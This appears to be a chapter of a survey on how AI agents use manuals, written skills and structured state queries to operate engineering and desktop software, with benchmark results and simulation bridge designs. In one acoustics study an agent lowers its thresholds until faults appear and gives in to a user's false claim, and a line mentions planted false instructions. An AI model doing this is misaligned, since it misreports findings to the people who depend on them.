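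These are single examples, not averages. An agent can also combine the two tools, for example by browsing a category when search results are unclear.

### How the search ranks commands

The query tool ranks entries with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. For an entry *D* and a query *Q*, it adds up a score for each word *t* in the query:

score(*D*, *Q*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k* + 1) / [*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *d* / *L*)]

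IDF(*t*) = ln[1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)]

Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is. *N* is the number of entries in the manual, and *n* is the number that contain the word. In PFC's manual, few commands mention "conveyor", so a match on it counts much more than a match on "set", which appears throughout.

The rest of the formula depends on *f*, the number of times the word occurs in the entry. More occurrences raise the score, but by less each time. The setting *k*, often 1.2, controls how quickly this effect levels off. At that value, in an entry of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1 and two multiply it by 1.375, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. The length of the entry is *d*, and the average length is *L*. A long entry contains more words of every sort, so a match in it is weaker evidence of relevance, and the formula lowers its score.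 The setting *b*, often 0.75, controls the size of this penalty, and a value of zero removes it.

Suppose an invented manual has 100 entries with an average length of 10 words. "Ball" occurs in 20 entries and "velocity" in 5, which gives them IDFs of 1.59 and 2.91. A search for "ball velocity" might then rank four entries like this:

| Entry | Words in entry | Times "ball" occurs | Times "velocity" occurs | Score |
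|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ball attribute` | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.59 × 1.375 + 2.91 × 1 = 5.10 |
| `ball fix` | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1.59 × 1.073 + 2.91 × 0.710 = 3.78 |
| `wall servo` | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2.91 × 1 = 2.91 |
| `ball property` | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.59 × 1.375 = 2.19 |

`ball fix` has the same matches as `ball attribute` but scores lower because it is twice as long. `wall servo` is about the wrong kind of object, yet it beats `ball property` because one match on a rare word counts for more than two matches on a common word. Han and colleagues' tool also weights each match by where it occurs. A match in the command's name counts most, and one in the description counts least. That would help `ball property`, since "ball" is in its name.

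### Manuals and worked examples for robot programs

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, tested retrieval on RAPID, the programming language of ABB's industrial robots. They first had a language model write five programs without documentation. All five had the structure of a complete program, but only one passed a check of its content. The model had invented the instructions `DIRead` and `DInput`, treated the output of `CTime()` as a number, and redefined built-in constants. None of this is valid RAPID, though it might look plausible to a general programmer.

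The model then had two sources to draw on, ABB's reference manual and 106 working programs from a vehicle manufacturer. The manual explains what an instruction does, and the programs show how instructions fit together. The programs also help with vocabulary, because a user asks the robot to "pick a part from the conveyor", while the manual describes instructions and data types.

To see how much the second source added, Zhou, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 queries and marked by hand which passages were relevant to each. Precision, the share of retrieved passages that were relevant, was 0.52 with the manual alone and 0.68 with both sources. Recall, the share of relevant passages that the search found, rose from 0.41 to 0.57. The third measure, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), shows how near the top of the results the first relevant passage comes:

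MRR = (1 / |*Q*|) × Σ 1 / rank(*q*)

Here |*Q*| is the number of queries, and rank(*q*) is the position of the first relevant passage for query *q*. If the first relevant passages for three queries ranked first, second and fourth, the MRR would be (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. The MRR for the manual alone was also 0.58, and with both sources it was 0.72.

These samples are very small. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%. In the retrieval test, the whole gain in MRR could come from four or five of the 30 queries, if their first relevant passage moved from far down the list to the top. Zhou, Chen and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, and they wrote the queries and judged the passages themselves. The comparison may also favour the second source by design. If they counted the example programs as relevant in both conditions, a search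 of the manual alone could not have found them, which would have lowered its recall.

The effect of retrieval on the finished programs is even harder to judge. All 21 programs written with retrieval were structurally complete, but so were the five written without it. A reviewing step checked the content of ten of the later programs and flagged four for faults such as missing tools, wrong data types and functions that would not compile. The tasks and checks were not matched, so the six out of ten that passed cannot be compared directly with the one out of five written without retrieval. The safest conclusion is that the model invented RAPID instructions when it had no documentation, and that retrieval did not remove every error.

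Other evidence supports showing examples as well as descriptions. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to tool declarations raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90%. But an agent with the right facts and examples may still have to work out the order of steps each time. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with written procedures in *ANYTHING2SKILL*.

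### Looking things up after an error

An agent can try a command without reading about it first and, if the program rejects the command, use the error message to decide what to look up. The message often contains better search terms than the user's request because it uses the program's own vocabulary.

Tsay, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Repairing Tool Calls Using Post-tool Execution Reflection and RAG* with kubectl, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across groups of computers. When a command failed, their software combined the user's request, the failed command and the error output into one query, then searched 101 pages of the official manual and 186 questions and answers from the help site StackExchange. A language model used the results to write a corrected command. For comparison, the same model also tried to correct the command from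 the error alone.

The test covered 772 failed commands and 11 models, and a repair passed if the new command ran without an error. The documents raised the pass rate for six models and lowered it for five. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 42% to 55%, while Mistral Large fell from 44% to 14%. The average across all 11 models fell from about 43% to 41%.

A command can run and still do the wrong thing, so Tsay and colleagues also checked by hand whether seven models' repairs of 25 errors answered the user's request. With documents, the average share of correct repairs rose from 29% to 36%. The small Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 4% to 28%. One failed command had requested a nonexistent object type, "alerts". Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B replaced it with a valid command that listed API versions. With the right manual page, it correctly requested "events". GPT-4o could make this correction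 with or without the page. As with the Box hubs, the documents helped most when the model did not already have the information.

The kind of document mattered as well. The five models with the highest pass rates averaged 47% with no documents, 43% with the manual alone and 53% with the StackExchange posts alone. This may be because the posts start from an error and explain how to fix it, while a manual page describes how a command works when used correctly. Developers might therefore do well to index any support forums for domain software along with the manual. All the models in this study are old by now, and newer ones may get more out of the manual.

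An agent can sometimes fix an error from the error message alone, without searching the manual. In one PFC session, Han and colleagues recorded five short trials that ended in an error, and the agent fixed each one on its next try using what the program had returned. One message listed the keywords that the command would accept.

### The wrong version of the manual

A search of the official manual can mislead an agent by returning a page for the wrong release. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch's Transformer component gained a "bias" setting in version 2.1, so a user who asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0 should be told that it doesn't exist. But the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 all describe the setting, so they resemble the question more closely than the 2.0 page does. An ordinary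 search by meaning ranked the 2.0 page last of seven.

Stuhlmann and colleagues tested retrieval with 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. With ordinary retrieval, four language models each answered between 34% and 58% of the questions correctly. With the researchers' own system, the range was 84% to 94%.

Most of the improvement came from a simple version filter. The system labels every passage with its version, identifies which version the question is about, and searches only that version's passages. With GPT-5.4 mini, this filter alone raised accuracy from 40.5% to 85.5%, and the full system reached 94.4%. The remaining gain came from questions about changes. There may be no page that states when a feature first appeared, since one version's manual describes the feature and the previous version's doesn't mention it. The system therefore compares each pair of consecutive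 versions in advance and stores the differences as searchable text.

The scores depend on the mix of questions, which a language model generated in roughly equal numbers for each of six types. Questions about versions may make up a smaller share of what users ask. An agent working in domain software has an advantage over a system that only answers questions, because it can read the version number from the running program and search only the matching manual.

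A model with the correct page in its context window can still write the wrong code, sometimes because it falls back on what it learned in training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries that were too recent to be in the training data of the 11 models they tested. They asked each model for a short program using the changed function. With only a notice of the change, the models took it into account about 75% of the time, and 42.55% of those programs ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Some programs still used the old function, and others called the new one with the wrong parameters. Prompting the models to reason first or check their own code raised the share that ran by another 11 points. The models were mostly small and are now well out of date, so current ones probably do better.

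*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of code for specific library versions, includes a similar case. The right function depended on whether the installed PyTorch version was old enough to lack a certain module. A coding assistant failed the task even though it could search the internet.

### When the documentation is wrong

Official manuals can be incomplete. In *The Command Line GUIde*, Kasibatla, Medleri Hiremath and colleagues (2025) had a language model read the manual pages of 20 common Unix commands and write a formal description of what each command accepts. They then tested the descriptions on real commands collected from the web. The description of `head`, which prints the first lines of a file, covered only 53% of the `head` commands. People often type `head -8` to get eight lines, but the manual page doesn't mention this form. After Kasibatla and colleagues added it by hand, the figure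 rose to 97%. An agent that relied on the same page might wrongly conclude that `head -8` is invalid. Han and colleagues guarded against such errors by checking their PFC and YADE documentation in the running programs.

Correct text can also go out of date. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied the short instruction files that programmers leave in a project for coding agents. They took three outdated instructions from real projects and ran agents on 22 repair tasks with each instruction left as it was, corrected or deleted, for 732 runs in all.

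One of the instructions was a command for testing the code, which pointed to a folder that had since moved. The agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. It ran no tests, but the shell usually reported success because the agents had sent the output through a second command that shortens long text, and that command succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the repair tested nothing in 19 of 40 runs. The agents generally noticed and found the right folder, which took Sonnet 5.5 about two extra tool calls per run, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. But no agent corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would have the same problem. Deleting the line was less effective than correcting it, because Sonnet 5.5 then had to work out how to run the tests.

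These instructions load automatically at the start of every session, so agents may rely on them more than on a page they find by searching. Another of the three gave the location of some code, but it had no effect because the tasks never required going there. Outdated text does harm only if the work leads the agent to it. The errors in this study were accidental, but someone can also plant false instructions in a document, which is a separate security problem.

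### When the agent does not look

A search tool is useful only if the agent calls it. In the PFC session, the agent ran four of its five failed trials without first checking the documentation. In one, it called `w.velocity()` to get a wall's velocity instead of the correct `w.vel()`. Such mistakes are minor in a quick trial but can be serious in a long simulation. Han and colleagues later gave one calibration task to seven models, three times each, and the only session that failed was also the only one in which the model never opened the manual.

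Developers can make the search automatic. The RobotStudio system searches the manual and the example programs for every request before the model writes any code. This guarantees a lookup, but it uses tokens on passages the model may not need, and the first search may miss something that becomes important only later. Han and colleagues let the agent decide whether to search and rely on error messages to prompt it to return to the manual. That works when the program rejects a bad command, but it would not have helped with the bolt hole in the earlier example, because the program would have accepted 2 as a valid position.

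## Written procedures for agents

In the bolt-hole example, the agent read the right entry in the manual but missed the rebuild step. A manual is organized by command, so an agent may not find all the steps of a job in one place. A skill is a short written procedure for one kind of job. It lists the steps in order and explains how to check the result.

### The parts of a skill

The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a `SKILL.md` file. This file begins with a header that gives the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder can also contain scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

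Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a template with the parts below in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. The right-hand column shows each part filled in for the bolt hole.

| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Name and description | move-hole: change the position of an existing hole |
| When to use it | The user gives a distance to move the hole or a new position |
| Preconditions | The project is open and its units are known |
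| Steps | Read the current position, calculate the new one, set it, rebuild the part |
| Common failures | The program accepts the position but the hole stays put: run the rebuild command |
| Verification | Measure the distance to the edge, then check that the bracket still lines up with the part it bolts to |

According to Anthropic, an agent's prompt at startup includes only the name and description of each installed skill. If a description fits the task, the model opens the full `SKILL.md`, and it opens scripts and references only when it needs them. `SKILL.md` files are usually short. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) downloaded about 767,000 public skills and found a median length of roughly 1,200 tokens, less than either of the two lookups in the PFC manual.

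The model can still open the wrong skill file. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of opened skills that were meant for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The success rate barely changed, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Opening irrelevant skills used extra tokens but apparently did little other harm.

### Runs with and without skills

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields. Most would take a human specialist at least an hour, and 28 would take more than four hours. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. An automatic grader passed or failed each run. The skills had to cover a class of problems without revealing the answer to the task. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find the right one.

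Skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination of model and harness improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. Gains also varied by harness for the same model. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

An agent that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also calculated a normalized gain:

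*g* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the pass rate without skills and *p*₁ the pass rate with them, so *g* is the share of failures that skills removed. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, and MiniMax M2.7 from 18.1% to 34.9%. The percentage-point gains are almost the same, but *g* is 32.6% for GPT-5.5 and 20.5% for MiniMax.

| Field | Gain (points) | With skills (%) | Without skills (%) | Tasks |
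|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8 | 42.0 | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 47.4 | 23.3 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4 | 29.5 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6 | 23.9 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3 | 19.1 | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2 | 37.6 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4 | 45.7 | 8 |

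Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised statistical methods and passed one run in 54. The skill named the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and gave the function calls for fitting it. Agents with the skill passed 37 runs in 54.

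The average gain probably overstates how much a typical skill helps on a typical task, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. On their 12-point quality scale, the benchmark's skills average 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested skills in conditions closer to ordinary use. For the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill, they searched 37,596 public skills for alternatives. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 36.2% of runs with no skill, 49.3% with the benchmark's skill, and 42.0% with the public skill that a language model ranked most relevant. The figures for a DeepSeek model were 29.0%, 44.9% and 40.6%. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B gained almost nothing from the benchmark's skill and passed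 two fewer of its 69 runs with the public one.

### Short skills and exhaustive ones

Li and colleagues grouped the tasks by the total length of their skill files. The two groups with the shortest files gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, the next group gained 14.5, and the group with the longest files, which had just five tasks, gained only 0.7. Nobody ran the same task with a long and a short version of one skill, so differences between the tasks may account for some of the gap.

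Agents also gained less when a task came with four or more skills (10.1 points) than with one (18.0) or with two or three (19.0). Cheng and colleagues found that coordination was part of the problem. On the 11 tasks with five or six skills, they kept the skills the same and added a plan that divided the work into stages, which raised pass rates by 15 to 18 points. A plan that also listed which files each step needed from earlier steps raised them by 21 to 27 points. In one task, agents had to read dates and totals from photographed receipts and enter them in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 failed all three runs with the stage plan and passed all three with the file plan, which required it to save the recognised text first. In one of the passing runs, it went back to that text, corrected the extracted figures and rebuilt the spreadsheet.

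### Skills that models write

People wrote the plans in that experiment, and specialists supplied the skills in SkillsBench. Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One session read the task and wrote a skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task using that skill. Pass rates were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

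Bad advice was only part of the problem. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skill. That should leave the score unchanged, so it doesn't explain why the agents did worse than with no skill. In one Claude Code task, the agent used up the run writing the skill before it had saved the required file. In another, the skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent reported a mass that differed from the expected answer by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill had warned against assuming millimetres, but Li and colleagues later changed the grader to accept either reading, so the task may have been ambiguous.

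A model can write a useful skill if it has better material. Jiang and colleagues had models write skills from records of earlier runs, then compared those skills with simpler kinds of help. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2 test set, with five runs per task.

| Help given | Made from | Runs passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0 |
| Plan of three to five steps | The task's instructions | 47.7 |
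| Test-first prompt | Earlier runs | 59.2 |
| Cleaned-up records | Earlier runs | 62.3 |
| Skill | Earlier runs | 79.2 |

The test-first prompt, which covered what counts as success, what to check along the way and how to verify the result, helped somewhat. The short plan did not help, so the skill's advantage doesn't come merely from having a brief list of steps. However, the skill drew on five successful runs of the same task it was meant to help with, while the plan drew only on the instructions. The cleaned-up records are a fairer comparison because they came from the same runs as the skill. Condensing those records into a procedure added about 17 points.

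The advantage mostly disappears in a broader comparison. Jiang and colleagues matched 528 sets of runs from three test collections, including some with skills made partly or entirely from failed runs. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with skills and 59.1% without. The 95% interval for the difference was −2.3 to +8.0 percentage points, so skills may have made no difference overall. On Terminal-Bench 2, skills made only from failures lowered the success rate from 59.4% to 51.6% for Codex and from 50.0% to 47.7% for Gemini.

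### Manuals, skills and both

Procedures can also come from a program's manual. Pan and colleagues had a language model go through a program's documentation passage by passage and list the procedures each passage could support. The model then wrote out each procedure, including when to use it, the steps, the constraints and the expected output, and dropped any that the passage didn't directly support. This produced 179 procedures, or skills, from 110 documents about GitHub's command-line program.

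They tested GPT-5.4 mini on that program and on qsv, which edits tables stored as text. They gave the agent no help, three retrieved documentation entries, skills, or both the entries and the skills.

| Help given | qsv (% of tasks) | GitHub (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 64.7 |
| Documentation | 95.4 | 76.5 |
| Skills | 92.0 | 82.3 |
| Both | 98.9 | 94.1 |

Agents did better with documentation than with skills on qsv tasks, and better with skills on GitHub tasks. Having both worked best for each tool. Pan and colleagues suggest that a qsv task often depends mainly on finding the right option, whereas a GitHub task more often requires choosing among many commands and combining them correctly. The skills were written from the same documentation, so any advantage they had came from how they presented the information.

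The explanation is plausible, but the test was probably small. The GitHub percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 17, and the qsv percentages to whole numbers out of 87. If those were the totals, skills beat documentation by one task on GitHub and lost by three on qsv, and adding skills to the documentation gained three tasks on each. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

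### Facts and procedures

Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to compare matched runs and judge how each skill had affected the work. The skill had mainly supplied a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a plan for checking, in 65.7% of cases, and mainly a fact that the agent lacked in only 4.5%. With skills, software setup failures fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the underlying method fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. Agents checked their work by reading it without running it in 11.7% of runs with skills and 12.5% without.

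One example involved speeding up a web shop's checkout page, which needed a user record, some settings, and a profile that the program could request only after it had the user record. When given records of earlier runs, the agent requested the user record and settings together and waited for both before requesting the profile. This took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. When given the skill, it made the same requests but asked for the profile as soon as the user record arrived, without waiting for the settings, which took 712 milliseconds on average.

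The share for facts may be small partly because these skills condensed earlier runs by agents, so they could contain little that an agent had not already found. A specialist can add facts that the agent would not find, as in the flood task.

Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, show how much one missing fact can matter. They asked an agent to find faults in synthetic recordings of the noise inside a car. They wanted to see how it performed with 13 Python scripts, which they call skills, although these are programs and not written procedures. Four scripts measured features of the sound, and nine each looked for one type of fault. They tested the agent in four conditions: without the scripts, with the scripts alone, with the scripts and documentation on how to use them, and with the scripts, the documentation and a file of threshold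 values that marked where a fault begins. The agent did each task ten times in each condition.

The hardest task was to find the type and time of every fault in a batch of 50 recordings. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed faults and false alarms. It was 0.29 without the scripts, 0.60 with them, 0.69 with the documentation and 1.00 with the thresholds. The documentation made no demonstrable difference overall. It raised the agent's score for naming the faults in a batch from 0.61 to 0.82. But when the user wrongly insisted that a clean recording was faulty, the agent answered correctly in nine out of ten runs without the documentation and three out of ten with it.

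With the documentation, the agent ran the fault-finding scripts in almost every run, whereas without it, the agent usually took a measurement and decided for itself. The documentation explained how to use the scripts but didn't give thresholds, so the agent still had to invent them. In both cases, when it found no fault, it lowered the thresholds until some appeared. The perfect score depends on every type of fault in the recordings having a script designed to find it.

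In a second experiment, Hildenbrand and colleagues asked the agent to design a sound-blocking structure and allowed it 60 simulations. In one run, it submitted a design that missed the target by half a decibel, with 53 simulations left. The agent had the tools to improve the design but no procedure for deciding when to stop, and the researchers conclude that a more capable model would not solve this problem.

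### When a skill misleads

A skill can also impose a procedure that the agent would do better without. The skills for SkillsBench's exam-scheduling task favour integer programming, an exact but demanding optimization method. Cheng and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, once by using a quicker approximate search. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three, and it spent most of one run debugging the exact method. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills. When its solver stopped in one run, it switched to an approximate method and checked the final files.

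It is hard to tell how common such losses are. Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, but the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs in 54. Cheng and colleagues report that on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. With three runs per condition, many tasks that agents pass about half the time would show this pattern by chance, so the true number is probably lower.

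A skill can also conflict with the project it is meant to help. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, 2026) started from 98 public programming skills and paired each with a real project. The few that helped supplied steps the agent would otherwise have left out, raising scores by up to 17.7 points. Cheng and colleagues describe the overall gains as limited and note that some skills made results worse because they clashed with the project. For example, a skill might recommend a function that is missing from the library version the project uses. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks also include skills that used extra tokens without improving the result.

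A skill on the right subject may still leave out the difficult part of the job. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to put medical test results into consistent units when the original units were not recorded. The public skill ranked most relevant could convert units, but only if the agent already knew them. The next one included the normal range for each test, which the agent could use to work out the units. Cheng and colleagues therefore broke each task into *N* operations and scored every skill on how well it supported them:

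Match = (*F* + 0.5 × *P* − *C*) / *N*

*F* is the number of operations the skill fully supports, *P* the number it partly supports, and *C* the number on which it conflicts with the task. A skill that fully supports three of five operations, partly supports one and conflicts on one scores (3 + 0.5 − 1) / 5 = 0.5. Choosing skills by this score instead of by general relevance gave each of three models three or four more successful runs out of 69. Cheng and colleagues devised the score after looking at these same tasks, so it may do less well on new ones.

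They also drew 17 recommendations for how to write skills from these runs. Skill writers should state when a skill does not apply, which requirements any alternative method must still meet, and when to stop retrying and switch. After any change, the agent should check the finished file again, because an earlier check may no longer hold. The exam-scheduling skills could have allowed an approximate search when the exact method was taking too long, as long as the timetable still met every rule.

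## Reading the live state of the program

A skill for moving a bolt hole can include a step for reading the hole's current position, but the agent has to get that position from the open project. It can look at the screen, search the program's log, or send a structured query, which is a request that returns named fields and values.

### What a query returns

For the bolt hole, the agent might send the query `get_feature("Hole_3")` and get this reply in JSON:

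```json
{
  "id": "Hole_3",
  "distance_from_left_edge": 18.5,
  "unit": "mm",
  "needs_rebuild": false,
  "revision": 412
}
```

The agent can use 18.5 directly in a calculation. With a screenshot, it would have to find the hole, pick out the right dimension and read the digits, and the program may not display the dimension at all. A log is text, but it lists past events. If it records a move of the hole to 20 mm, the agent still has to check whether anyone later undid the move.

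Until the program rebuilds the part, a query could return the new dimension while the hole is still in its old place. The agent can use `needs_rebuild` to detect when the two may differ. The revision number goes up with every change to the project, so the agent can check later whether its reading is out of date.

*LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides queries like this for Unreal Engine, software for making games and simulations. Before furnishing a room, the agent lists the objects already in it and can request the location and rotation of each. It also takes pictures from several angles, and the paper shows it using them to correct errors such as a vase floating in midair. To find the same error in the coordinates, the agent would have to compare the vase's height with the table's.

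### Structured state and screenshots compared

*ASIL* (Xie and Chen, 2026) compared a structured interface with a screenshot interface on 380 tasks in 15 programs, including Blender, GIMP and LibreOffice. With the structured interface, the agent received a JSON description of the program's state and replied with named operations, such as setting a value. With the screenshot interface, it received screenshots and replied with clicks and keystrokes. GPT-5.4 passed 81.6% of the tasks with the structured interface and 6.6% with screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 81.2% and 26.6%.

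These gaps don't isolate the value of structured state, because the agents also acted on the programs in different ways and only the JSON prompts included hints about what counted as success. The hints probably explain little of the gap, since GPT-5.4 passed 29 of 30 sample tasks with them and 26 without. The screenshot scores are also unusually low. Working from the screen, GPT-5.4 passed more than half of Zhou and colleagues' desktop tasks. Xie and Chen made their tasks harder by requiring complete workflows. On 60 of the easier tasks, the screenshot scores rose to 15.0% for GPT-5.4 and 53.3% for Sonnet 4.6.

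A smaller test in GIMP kept the operations the same. On 44 tasks, the average score was 44.1 with structured state alone and 43.7 with a screenshot added at every step, so the screenshots did not improve the average score even though GIMP is an image editor. Xie and Chen suggest that the agent was limited by the operations it had available, not by what it could see. Measuring how much the structured state contributes would also require a test with only screenshots and the same operations.

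Many programs can't be queried this way. Some have an accessibility tree, a list of on-screen controls meant for aids such as screen readers, but the list can be incomplete, and others have none. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, uses screenshots for its main results because they are available on every system.

### Deciding what to return

A program's state can contain far more than an agent needs. Liang, Groll and Sin (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-Friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, connected Claude to a commercial simulator of chemical plants. One example file, for a column that separates methanol from water, had 2,006 variables. The agent started with a list of the equipment, then requested the variables for the pieces that seemed important. It read 356 variables and reported 24 to the user, all with correct values.

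A tool that returns everything at once can fill much of the context window. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) connected Claude to UPPAAL, a model checker that can test whether a property holds in every possible run of a model of a timed system. In one session, the command for reading the UPPAAL model returned about 380 kilobytes, or about 95,000 tokens at four characters per token, because the file also contained stored simulation data. Leaving that data out by default would solve this, as long as the agent could still request it.

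How a tool organizes the state also matters. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, Xie and Chen's smaller set of fields and operations beat LibreOffice's own programming interface, which gives access to all its automation functions, by 28 to 38 percentage points. On 20 tasks in draw.io, which already has an MCP server made for agents, their set did no better than that server with GPT-5.4 and did worse with Sonnet 4.6.

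Objects also need names that stay the same between a query and the next command. Position in a list is a poor name, because deleting the first hole makes the third hole the second. LychSim gives every object a unique name and returns an error if the agent tries to reuse one. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of administrative work for hospitals and insurers, can give the agent a fixed identifier for every button and field. Real systems usually don't expose such identifiers, so an agent that depends on them may do worse in an actual hospital.

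A tool can read the program's state afresh for each query or return a saved copy. A saved copy is faster and doesn't interrupt the program, but it can go out of date. This matters little for the program's version number but a lot for the position of a hole that someone is moving.

### Reading a simulation while it runs

A running simulation changes while the agent is reading it. Suppose two touching grains of sand, each 2 mm across, both move right by 0.01 mm per step. At step 1,000, their centres are at 10.00 mm and 12.00 mm. The agent reads the first grain's position at that step but doesn't read the second's until step 1,020, when the second grain has reached 12.20 mm. Each reading is correct, but because they come from different steps, the centres seem to be 2.20 mm apart, which would leave a gap of 0.20 mm between grains that never separated.

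Han and colleagues compare this to a photograph taken from a fast train. The camera records line by line while the train moves, so the scenery looks distorted. To avoid the same problem in PFC and YADE, they put a small server called a bridge inside each program. The bridge receives code from the agent and makes sure that each read happens within a single step.

PFC runs engine commands only on its main thread, which also handles the console. The bridge receives requests on a background thread, so it can accept them even when the main thread is busy. It puts full scripts in the main queue, and also any code snippets that arrive when no script is running. When PFC's window is open, a timer takes one item at a time from this queue and runs it on the main thread.

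A long simulation can occupy the main thread for hours, and nothing else in the main queue can run until it ends. The bridge therefore has a second queue, the cycle queue. PFC lets other code register a callback, a function that the engine runs once in every cycle, or step, of the simulation. When a snippet arrives during a simulation, the bridge puts it in the cycle queue, and the callback runs it on the main thread in the next cycle. The simulation waits until the snippet finishes, so everything the snippet reads comes from the same step. The bridge rejects any snippet that would advance the simulation, because the callback is already running inside a step.

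A second callback checks every cycle whether the agent has asked to stop. If so, it ends the script but leaves the model in memory at the step it had reached. Commands that create or restore a model erase PFC's callbacks, so the bridge re-registers both of its callbacks before every engine command it issues. Requests for a script's progress don't need either queue, because the bridge keeps its own record of each script's status and output.

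YADE can run a simulation on a background thread, but its graphical interface works only on the main thread. The bridge runs scripts in the background and snippets on the main thread, which keeps the window responsive and lets a snippet capture a picture of the model. But the simulation keeps running while a snippet reads the model, as in the example of the two grains. To prevent this, the bridge adds a short check at the start of every simulation step. If a snippet needs to read the model, the simulation waits at that check until the snippet has finished.

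Stopping a script also works differently in YADE. The bridge pauses the simulation at the end of the step and ends the script from outside the simulation loop, because an error raised mid-step would crash the program. A script can accidentally remove the bridge's check by replacing YADE's list of things to do in each step, so the bridge restores the check before every run.

Han and colleagues tried this in a YADE session in which the modeller asked, partway through a run, for information that the script wasn't recording. The agent read how the contacts between grains were arranged and made a picture of the forces passing through them. The curve from this run was identical to that from a run without the extra reads, so reading had not disturbed the simulation. But the bridge controls only the timing of a snippet, not what it does. A snippet can also change the model, so the agent must write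 code that only reads if the model is to stay unchanged.

In 14 of the 21 sessions of the calibration test with seven models, the agent read a simulation while it was running, and in eight of those it stopped the simulation because of what it found. Servers for other engineering programs, including COMSOL and PLAXIS 3D, can at most report the progress of a calculation or cancel it.

A bridge like this requires an engine that runs a callback in every cycle and includes a scripting language in which a server can listen for requests during a run. The design suits engines that advance in many short steps and have a consistent state at the end of each one. An engine that spends an hour solving one large set of equations would rarely reach such a state.

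### Named decisions in a card game

The card game Slay the Spire II has no scripting interface like Blender's, and its state is spread across game objects, menus and pop-up screens. Yang and colleagues also built a bridge inside the running game. Read requests go into a queue, and the game's main thread handles up to ten per frame, so the bridge doesn't read objects while the game is changing them.

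The bridge then sorts what is on the screen into one of 15 named decision states, such as `combat_play` for a fight, `card_reward` for choosing a new card and `map_select` for choosing where to go next. A separate program outside the game reduces each state to a short JSON record with the fields needed for the next move. In a fight, these include the player's cards, the possible targets and the energy available to play cards. The agent replies with one of 24 actions, such as playing a card or choosing a place on the map.

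This gives the agent much less to work through than a full list of the game's objects, but the designers must decide in advance what matters. An update to the game could add a new type of screen or change the objects that the bridge reads. Yang and colleagues wrote 14 automated tests to catch such problems.

### What the user has selected

An agent that shares a program with a person may also need to know what that person is doing. UPPAAL's `getContext` tool returns the user's current selection and any recent changes to the model. If the user asks about "this transition", the agent can look up which one is selected.

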